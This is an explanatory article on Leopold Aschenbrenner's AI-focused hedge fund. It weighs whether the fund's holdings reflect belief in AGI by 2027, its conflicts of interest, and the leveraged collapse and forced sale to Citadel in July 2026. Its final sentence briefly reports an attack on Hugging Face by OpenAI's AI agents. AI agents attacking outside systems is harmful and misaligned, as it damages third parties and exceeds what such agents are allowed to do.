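The filing fits either a partial hedge or something close to a bet on a decline. Subtracting the puts from the shares does not show which, because the price of a put moves by only part of the change in the share price. If the fund's puts gained 20 cents for every dollar the shares fell, they offset about $1.7 billion of shares. That would be a partial hedge, and the fund would still have lost money in a general fall. If they gained 50 cents, they would be close to a bet on a decline, because they offset $4.2 billion, slightly more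 than all the shares the fund disclosed.

The fund's trading before and after March suggests that the puts it held that month were a hedge, not a bet that the chip boom was over. It had bought puts on a chip-industry fund by June 2025 and on Nvidia, Broadcom, Micron and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC by September, but had none of them left at the end of the year. It kept adding to its AI shares throughout. By June 2026 it had again got rid of every put and owned about $5.6 billion of Micron shares, which would have required a very quick change of mind if the March puts had been a bet against chips.

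The fund may also have been protecting shares that outsiders couldn't see. When it ran into trouble in July, it lost money on shares in SK Hynix, a Korean memory-chip maker, among other holdings. If it already owned those shares in March, puts on Micron and the chip industry would have been an obvious way to insure them. The Hindustan Times points out that nobody outside the fund can be sure without knowing the strike prices, the expiry dates and any offsetting positions.

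### Which bets depended on AGI

Aschenbrenner told Patel in 2024 that "if AGI were priced in tomorrow, you could maybe make 100x". That gain would depend on what other investors come to believe. A fund that buys shares before a wave of excitement about AGI and sells them during it makes money even if AGI never arrives.

No position in the filings clearly depended on AGI arriving by about 2027. Vistra could sell more electricity, and IREN could rent out its sites, as long as companies kept building data centres. SanDisk and Micron would profit from a memory shortage regardless of what the models could do. An investor who expected AGI in 2045 but thought Microsoft and Meta would spend far more on computing than the market assumed could have held almost the same positions.

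The fund's bets against companies that AI might replace come closer to showing belief in the forecast. It held puts on Infosys, an Indian outsourcing firm whose clients might need it less if software could do the work of its staff. But those puts had a notional value of only $8.9 million in December 2025 and $6.8 million in March 2026, a tiny part of the total. The fund's short sales of software companies such as Adobe were probably much larger, since they contributed to its losses in July. Either bet could pay off without AGI, because ordinary coding and design tools could take customers from both kinds of company.

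The Anthropic stake would have been worth far more if the company had built AGI, but investors were also buying part of a business with fast-growing sales. The Hindustan Times gives Anthropic's valuation in the May round as $65 billion. That is probably the amount it raised, since 量子位's *Anthropic老大的唯一直属员工，就是AI股神的未婚妻* (2026) put its value at $965 billion the following month. The other buyers at that price cannot all have shared Aschenbrenner's timeline, and they could have invested for the sales growth alone.

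The fund's holdings are only weak evidence that Aschenbrenner believed in AGI by 2027, because investors who expected only a long spending boom might also have bought shares like these. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90 per cent of investors who believed in AGI by 2027 would have bought them, along with 60 per cent of those who expected only the boom. An observer who began by thinking that Aschenbrenner was equally likely to be in either group should then raise the chance that he believed in AGI by 2027 from 50 to 60 per cent.

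The holdings are much better evidence that Aschenbrenner believed in the buildout. He put 43 per cent of his first disclosed portfolio into electricity producers, which only a manager who took physical constraints seriously would have done. The filings show little sign of the race with China. The fund held both puts and calls on TSMC, which Manuel connects partly with the political risk to Taiwan. That position would make money if the shares moved sharply in either direction, and it doesn't indicate who would reach superintelligence first.

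### Interest rates as a sharper test

In January 2023 the economists Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that real interest rates, which are what lenders earn after inflation, would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon. If they are right, a bet that real rates will rise may be a more revealing sign of belief in the forecast.

People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow, and those who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason to save for retirement. In both cases fewer people want to lend, so borrowers must offer higher interest rates. The test therefore works whether someone is hopeful or frightened about AI, which is true of few bets on shares.

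A standard formula gives the size of the effect when growth is certain:

r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ measures how impatient people are, g is the growth rate of their consumption, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them as they get richer. If ρ is 1 per cent, θ is 1 and people expect growth of 2 per cent, the rate is 3 per cent. If they expect growth of 30 per cent, the rate is 31 per cent. The three economists used 30 per cent growth as their benchmark for transformative AI. A risk of extinction adds roughly its annual probability to the rate.

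Actual markets would react less, because most investors would give explosive growth only a small chance. But even a modest change in real rates has a large effect on the price of long-term bonds. If the real rate rose from 2 to 5 per cent, an inflation-protected bond that made a single payment in 20 years would lose about 44 per cent of its value. Long-term real rates were low when the economists wrote, so they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within the next few decades.

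Someone who was sure of AGI by 2027 could therefore bet against long-term inflation-protected bonds. Few investors who expected only an AI spending boom would make that bet. If 30 per cent of investors who believe in AGI by 2027 would make the bet, and only 3 per cent of other investors would, then seeing an investor make it would raise the probability that the investor is a believer from 50 per cent to 91 per cent.

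The test is imperfect because heavy corporate borrowing for data centres, in the trillions, or a large government deficit could push up real rates without AGI. The bet also pays only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to collect, which makes it unattractive to anyone who expects a catastrophe. Some economists doubt that rates follow the formula closely, because central banks, pension funds and foreign governments buy bonds for other reasons.

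Aschenbrenner's 13F filings show no bet against bonds in any quarter up to June 2026. Managers report options on the larger listed bond funds, so puts on those funds would have appeared. But a hedge fund would more naturally sell bonds short or use futures and swaps, which the form leaves out. He may have made the bet in one of those ways, or decided that AI shares offered a better return on the same belief.

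### His own money and other people's

Little of the money at risk in the fund was Aschenbrenner's own. According to the Form ADV, the adviser and people connected with it owned about 4 per cent of the fund in early 2026, and outsiders owned the rest. The fund's gross assets were $9.28 billion, so the insiders' combined stake was worth at most about $370 million, and less if the fund had borrowed. Aschenbrenner's own share was smaller still unless his colleagues had nothing invested.

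Keeping almost everything he owned in one volatile fund would still be a serious commitment for a man of 24. If he privately thought the essays were nonsense, he would probably have moved some of the money somewhere safer. But he may have invested little at first, since he had worked for only a few years before starting the fund, and some of his later stake presumably came from gains and fees.

Those fees weaken the evidence further. The firm charges both a percentage of assets and a share of profits, according to FINTRX's *Situational Awareness LP*. Suppose it charged the traditional hedge-fund rates of 2 per cent of assets and 20 per cent of gains on a $1 billion fund in which insiders owned 4 per cent. Its actual terms may differ.

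- If the fund rose by half, the insiders would gain $20 million on their own money and collect about $115 million in fees from everyone else.
- If it fell by half, they would lose $20 million on their own money but still collect about $19 million in fees.

The example ignores the cost of running the firm and the future income its owners would lose if investors left. Even so, a manager on those terms could sensibly make a bet he thought had only a moderate chance of success. Making the bet does not show that he was as confident as the essays sound.

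The investors who supplied the rest of the money were also acting on their beliefs, but they had even less reason to care about the forecast for 2027. Someone like Graham Duncan could have invested because he expected Aschenbrenner and Shulman to choose good AI shares.

Publicity also helped the fund. Goldman describes the essays as a book-length investment thesis and says that they and the fund reinforce each other. A famous forecast attracts investors, and the fund earns fees on their money whether or not the forecast comes true. By 2026 other people were copying Aschenbrenner's trades, which can push up the price of shares a fund already owns. He knew that the public would see each 13F, so the disclosed holdings were partly a public statement and are weaker evidence of his private views than the undisclosed ones would be.

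None of this suggests that Aschenbrenner was insincere. By his own account, he was already making these predictions at OpenAI, when he had no fund to promote. Those earlier predictions are in some ways more convincing evidence of his belief than the fund's holdings.

### Conflicts of interest

The fund invested in companies that would benefit from the construction policies the essays had recommended. At the end of 2025 it had $133 million of shares in the gas producer EQT, smaller holdings in the oilfield companies Liberty Energy and ProPetro, and much larger ones in CoreWeave, IREN and Applied Digital. Aschenbrenner was advising Washington on a subject in which his investors had billions of dollars at stake.

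The timing does not suggest that Aschenbrenner traded around government decisions. He reduced the EQT holding by 43 per cent in the quarter when President Trump signed the permitting order. He published the essays before all these purchases, so they cannot have been an attempt to raise the price of shares the fund already held, though he was setting up the firm at the time.

Aschenbrenner's financial interests did not always match his recommendations. In March 2026 the fund would have profited if tighter export controls had hurt Nvidia's shares, but three months later it owned billions of dollars of American memory-chip shares that such controls might also have hurt. The Anthropic stake created another conflict, because the merger of laboratories that he had predicted could turn out badly for private shareholders. As an investor, he had a reason to hope that the merger, his best-known political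 forecast, would not happen or would at least happen later than he had predicted.

Aschenbrenner's marriage to Avital Balwit, Dario Amodei's chief of staff at Anthropic, raises a different problem. 量子位 reported in June 2026 that she was Amodei's only direct subordinate. Someone in that job could learn about new models, fundraising and large orders for computing power before the public did. That information could affect the value of the fund's stake in Anthropic and of the data-centre and chip companies it traded. No public evidence suggests that she passed on confidential information or that he used it.

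Goldman, who learned of the engagement from the fund's spokesperson, mentions no safeguards. Anthropic could, for example, have kept Balwit out of decisions that affected the fund, or the fund could have avoided trading in Anthropic's main suppliers. American law requires investment advisers to have written policies against misusing inside information, so the firm should have had at least general rules. Neither company appears to have published any rules about the marriage.

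The Anthropic stake may no longer be part of the problem, because the fund may have sold it. The first reports after the fund's forced sale in July said it had kept the shares. But *Situational Awareness sold its Anthropic stake at a 20% discount* (Dina, 2026) reported that it had sold them, citing a later reconstruction by the Wall Street Journal.

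## The fund's forced sale in July 2026 and the author's standing since

Aschenbrenner's fund lost about two-thirds of its investors' money in July 2026. To repay its lenders, it sold most of its listed shares to Citadel, a much larger hedge fund. Aschenbrenner's fund survived, and by November he was discussing a relaunch.

### Two years of gains

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the fund had gained 47 per cent after fees in the first half of that year. The German article *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026) puts the gain for all of 2025 at 193 per cent, so investors' money roughly doubled in the second half. Barchart (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, put the gain from January to May 2026 at about 270 per cent. According to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*, Aschenbrenner reported a gain of 439 per cent for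 the first half of 2026. If both figures for 2026 are right, the fund gained about 46 per cent in June alone.

These numbers come from the fund's letters or from unnamed people who knew its results, not from published accounts. Each number applies only to people who had invested by the start of the period it covers. An investor with $100 in the fund at the start of 2026 had $539 at the end of June and about $178 a month later. Someone who invested $100 at the start of July had $33 by the end of the month.

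### July 2026

Chip shares peaked on 22 June and then fell for five weeks. Salkunrakentaja's *Nelinkertainen vipu kaatoi hetkessä tähtisijoittajan tekoälyrahaston* (2026), an article on a Finnish investment site, reports that the main American index of chip companies lost 28.6 per cent. It attributes the fall partly to SK Hynix's listing of shares in the United States on 10 July, which led investors to unwind bets they had made on Korean shares with borrowed money. Lenders also began to doubt, it says, that companies could keep financing the data-centre boom at current interest rates. By late July, insuring CoreWeave's debt against default for five years cost about 8.55 per cent of the debt each year, which by a common formula implied a roughly even chance of default over that period.

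The fund's largest holdings, including SK Hynix, CoreWeave, Micron, Bloom Energy and the cloud company Nebius, fell by 35 to 47 per cent in July. Its short sales should have offset some of the losses, but they lost money too, because they were bets against software companies such as Adobe, whose shares rose.

On Friday 24 July, Aschenbrenner sent investors his half-year letter. He admitted that the fund had "not been immune" to the sell-off but said the sell-off had created some of the most attractive opportunities since early 2025. He invited investors to add money by 1 August, but they did not do so in time.

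Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America had lent the fund money against the shares it held. As the shares fell, the banks made margin calls, demanding more collateral. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a cycle in which Aschenbrenner sold shares to meet the calls, his sales pushed prices down further, and the banks asked for more collateral. Rival traders had reportedly worked out what he owned and were selling the same shares short, expecting he would have to sell.

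By Wednesday 29 July Aschenbrenner was also trying to sell private holdings. He approached the investment firms Sequoia and Greenoaks about several, including $3.5 billion of Anthropic shares, but no deal followed. That morning Citadel's executives contacted the fund, according to Reuters' *With Situational Awareness AI deal, Citadel's Griffin rides to the rescue again*. Citadel's founder, Ken Griffin, spoke to Aschenbrenner and studied the portfolio all night with his senior staff. Patrick and John Collison, two of the fund's first backers, spent hours at its offices while Aschenbrenner negotiated with Citadel and another hedge fund, Millennium. The trading firm Jane Street, reportedly an investor in the fund, also looked at the portfolio but did not buy.

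Citadel bought the shares before the market opened on Thursday 30 July, at more than 10 per cent below market value. Many of them rose by 20 per cent or more that day. Citadel later sold the shares at a profit, according to *Hedge fund of the year* (2026), an awards article by the trade publication Risk.net.

Aschenbrenner wrote to investors the same day, "We let you down." He said the fund had lost 67 per cent in July but was still up about 80 per cent for the year, and that it had repaid its loans and closed its short sales. He took full responsibility but also compared the episode to a bank run and partly blamed short sellers. The investment blogger quoththeraven replied in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s Short Seller Fairy Tale* that borrowing creates far more selling pressure than short sellers could. The blogger's argument is more convincing. Short sellers may have made the fall steeper, but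 an investor without loans could have waited for the rebound on Thursday.

Reports differ on what the fund kept. Several say that Citadel took its entire public portfolio, but *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026) says that Citadel bought only the part financed with borrowed money. The fund also kept private investments, above all its stake in Anthropic. The later report that it had sold this stake at a discount was either wrong or referred to only part of it, because Aschenbrenner still described Anthropic as a major holding in November.

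### How large the fund was

News organisations gave three very different figures for the fund's peak size and also disagreed about the size of the sale and how much was left. Entrepreneur's *This 24-Year-Old Hedge Fund Prodigy Was Called the ‘Nostradamus of AI’* repeats the New York Times figures.

| | Figure | Original report | What it may count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | Well over $20 billion | Wall Street Journal | Investors' money around the end of May |
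| Peak | $30 billion | New York Times | Investors' money at the start of July |
| Peak | $45 billion | CNBC | Everything the fund held, including shares bought with loans |
| Sale | $16 billion | Reuters | The listed shares at late-July prices |
| Sale | About $20 billion | New York Times | Possibly also shares sold to other buyers that week |
| Left | $10 billion | Wall Street Journal | Investors' remaining money |
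| Left | $8 billion | New York Times | Unclear |

The two lower estimates of the peak may be the same measure at dates a month apart. If investors had a little over $20 billion in the fund at the end of May, a gain of 46 per cent in June would have raised that to about $30 billion. A loss of 67 per cent would then have left $10 billion, the figure the Wall Street Journal reported.

The $45 billion is probably a broader measure than investors' capital. *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* says that it included loans and private stakes, whereas Roytburg calls it capital. If investors had owned $45 billion, a loss of 67 per cent would have left them with about $15 billion, which nobody reported. The broader measure also fits the fund's Form 13F for the end of June, which listed $20.24 billion of American shares but left out SK Hynix's Korean shares and the private stakes.

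Reports differ on the size of the sale. According to Entrepreneur, the fund tried to sell about $20 billion of shares over 30 hours and Citadel bought "much of it", so the Reuters figure could refer to a smaller part of the same sale. Or, because prices were moving quickly, the two news organisations may have reached different figures by valuing the shares on different days. It is also unclear why the New York Times reported $2 billion less in the fund afterwards. It may have put a lower value on the private stakes, which have no market price.

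### What the borrowing did

Roytburg reports that Aschenbrenner borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital. If a fund borrows $3 for each $1 of its own and buys $4 of shares, a 25 per cent fall in the shares wipes out its capital, because it owes the remaining $3 to its lenders. If it borrows $4, a 20 per cent fall is enough.

That ratio must have applied to only part of the Situational Awareness fund, or to only the last days of July. Otherwise, the fall of at least 35 per cent in the fund's main holdings would have left it owing more than it owned, yet it repaid the banks and had billions of dollars left. *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* also defines the ratio differently, as about four dollars of shares for each dollar of capital, which means borrowing three.

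A fund's ratio of shares to capital rises by itself when prices fall, because the loans stay the same size. An example shows how most of the reported figures could fit together. The split between private stakes and shares is invented, and the example leaves out the short sales and any shares the fund sold earlier in the month:

- At the start of July, the fund holds $8 billion of private stakes and $37 billion of listed shares. It owes $15 billion, so investors own $30 billion.
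- The shares fall by 45 per cent, to about $20.4 billion. After subtracting the loans, only $5.4 billion of that belongs to investors, so the fund has almost $4 of shares for each dollar of capital in them.
- The fund sells the shares at a 10 per cent discount for $18.3 billion and repays the banks. It has $3.3 billion in cash and $8 billion of private stakes, or $11.3 billion in all.

Losses on Adobe and the other short sales would bring the total closer to $10 billion. By this account, the fund began July with only 50 cents of debt for each dollar of capital, and the alarming ratio resulted from the fall. Only the fund's lenders and auditors could confirm this.

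Without loans, the same investments would have fallen from $30 billion to about $19 billion, and no bank could have made the fund sell.

### Subpoenas, new shares and a relaunch

Parmar, Doherty and White (2026) reported in *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* that the SEC subpoenaed major Wall Street banks in August for information about the fund's trading. The subpoenas are not a finding of wrongdoing. An SEC inquiry into a firm's trading does not necessarily target that firm, and it can end without any action. The fund said that regulators could be expected to examine high-profile funds with dramatic losses, and that it would cooperate.

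Aschenbrenner was investing again by then. On 6 August, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a new $400 million bet. This may have been the fund's stake in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out AI chips, although CNBC reported that the fund returned to public markets in September.

The fund's 13F for the end of September lists nine positions worth $1.58 billion, according to *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* (Singh, 2026). About two-thirds of that was the notional value of call options on Nebius, SanDisk, Bloom Energy and a fund of memory-chip shares. Only about $533 million was in shares owned outright, including $441 million of SharonAI. The other four shareholdings were in CleanSpark, IREN, Bitdeer and Fermi, which build or convert sites for data centres.

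AI shares fell sharply again in October. SharonAI lost 58 per cent that month and another 11 per cent in the first half of November. NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* (2026) cites CNBC's finding that every holding on the September list had fallen since. The filing does not show whether Aschenbrenner kept them. If he did, the SharonAI stake lost about $276 million, or less than 3 per cent of a $10 billion fund. The most he could lose on call options was what he had paid for them. He was still making concentrated bets on the same kinds of company, but a fall like July's could no longer threaten the fund.

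Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reported on 19 November that Aschenbrenner had talked to banks and investors about a "Situational Awareness 2.0". It would borrow again and might raise money in 2027, though he had not settled either plan. JPMorgan had withdrawn its lending. He had reportedly held talks with the investment bank Jefferies, which had once turned the fund away over concerns about its hedging. The firm had grown from eight employees to about 30 and was looking for a chief risk officer.

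Five days later he wrote to investors that the fund had lost 65 per cent in the third quarter, which left it up 88.5 per cent for the year to September. That implies a gain of about 6 per cent over August and September. IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026) quotes him admitting that "the fund itself should never have been at risk". After Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, about 70 per cent of the portfolio was in listed companies, according to am730's *「AI股神」旗下基金據報第三季蝕65% 首9月回報率近九成*.

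The letter also contained new forecasts. Unless governments banned AI, he wrote, "a civilization of alien geniuses" would appear in 2028, and 2027 might be the last year that felt normal. He does not seem to have pushed back the essays' timetable. He thought Anthropic's annualised revenue could reach $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027, or $420 billion under heavy restrictions. Analysts expected revenue of $130 billion for the whole year. An annualised figure for December can be far above the year's total when sales are growing quickly, but his forecast was still far more optimistic than theirs.

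### Whether the results test the forecast

By the end of June 2026 the fund had multiplied its first investors' money by about sixteen. That gain does not confirm the forecast, since the same shares could have risen as much in a spending boom without AGI.

The forced sale is equally poor evidence against AGI by 2027. Investors sold in July because they were worried about borrowing costs and the return on data-centre spending, not because AI had stopped improving. The short seller Jim Chanos, whom the newsletter Notes from the Circus quotes, estimated that the largest cloud companies' return on each extra dollar of investment had fallen from 100 to 25 per cent in a year and a half. If he is right, that is a serious problem for the buildout. But the newsletter also points out that many people who bought internet shares in 1999 lost their money, even though the internet became as important as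 its admirers had claimed.

Faster progress can hurt AI shares. Some investors sold in the autumn because Dario Amodei and Sam Altman had talked about slowing development. If governments or companies slow down because AI is becoming dangerously capable, Aschenbrenner could be right about the technology and still lose money on data centres.

In November, AI shares fell while forecasters came to expect faster AI progress. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, published a report on how much AI was speeding up AI research. The blogger thezvi wrote in *AI #194* that many forecasters then brought their dates forward, and that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, now expected an intelligence explosion in 2027. Research like METR's is much better evidence about Aschenbrenner's date than the price of SanDisk shares. Thezvi also warned readers not to dismiss these forecasters completely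 if nothing dramatic happened in 2027, since people who give honest probabilities will often see events arrive later than they expected.

The events of July are some evidence about Aschenbrenner's judgement. American chip shares had fallen by more than a third in 2022, so a large fall was possible, yet he ran a fund that could not withstand one. He then invited investors to add money six days before the sale. Notes from the Circus argues, without accusing him of lying, that his belief in the essays' thesis led him to disregard the arithmetic of his loans. If so, readers have some reason to trust the essays' confident tone less, but not to reject their projections of computing power, which anyone can check separately.

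### Whether investors copied the fund

Some investors evidently traded on the fund's disclosures. Barchart reports that shares in T1 Energy, a small energy company, surged after the fund disclosed a stake. SharonAI's shares rose by more than 50 per cent after the fund's November letter began to circulate, according to Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important*. In the letter, the fund argued that spare computing power would soon become much more valuable, which favoured SharonAI. The fund had owned about a fifth of SharonAI's main class of shares in September. If it still held them, the rise was worth roughly $80 million to it at mid-November prices.

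These jumps were in small companies' shares, and neither report identifies the buyers. Some may have agreed with Aschenbrenner, while others may only have expected his followers to buy. SharonAI's shares had also fallen so far in October that they might have partly recovered without him.

The delay in publishing 13F filings made copying them a poor strategy in 2026. The list of holdings for the end of June became public in mid-August, about two weeks after Citadel had bought most of what was on it. The September list came out on 16 November, after the October fall. Traders who bet against the fund in July could not have relied on the June filing, because it was not yet public. They must have used the March list, market gossip or the pattern of the fund's trading.

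Copying him, like the analyst's advice during the DeepSeek sell-off, shows trust in a fund manager more than agreement with the essays. The SharonAI jump is slightly better evidence of agreement because it followed a written argument, but that argument was about the price of computing power. The jump also shows that some investors still followed him four months after he lost most of the money other investors had placed with him.

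### His reputation after July

In March, Fortune (2026) had called Aschenbrenner "a kind of prophet of the AI age". After the sale, journalists mocked the fund's name, and critics quoted in Mint's *'Saviour or a vulture?'* said that he had no experience managing money and had been lucky rather than skilled.

Most commentators criticised Aschenbrenner's investing rather than his essays. The Decoder and Stanciuc both blamed his borrowing but conceded that he might be right about AI. Jerry Diao, who runs a Wall Street training company, told Salkunrakentaja that many people had seen the collapse coming, but that Aschenbrenner's view of AI could still prove correct in the long run. In November, Elon Musk agreed with Aschenbrenner's predictions about superintelligence but added that the timing of investments "matters immensely".

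By early December some of the coverage was respectful again. The Hindustan Times article credits the essays with more or less predicting the industrial transformation under way. It mocks parts of the new letter but treats Aschenbrenner's closeness to the AI companies as valuable. According to the letter, for example, his fund arranged the first meeting between Anthropic and SK Hynix, a major chip supplier. If that is accurate, he played a direct part in bringing the two companies together, through his fund and his contacts, two years after he published the essays.

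There is no sign that the losses changed anyone's mind in Washington. Hardly any officials had publicly credited Aschenbrenner before July, so they had little praise to retract, and none appears to have cited the losses as a reason to reject the essays. The only known government response was the SEC's interest in the fund's trading. President Trump created his Super Intelligence Force about two months after the sale, but the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face had given officials a more pressing reason to talk about superintelligence.
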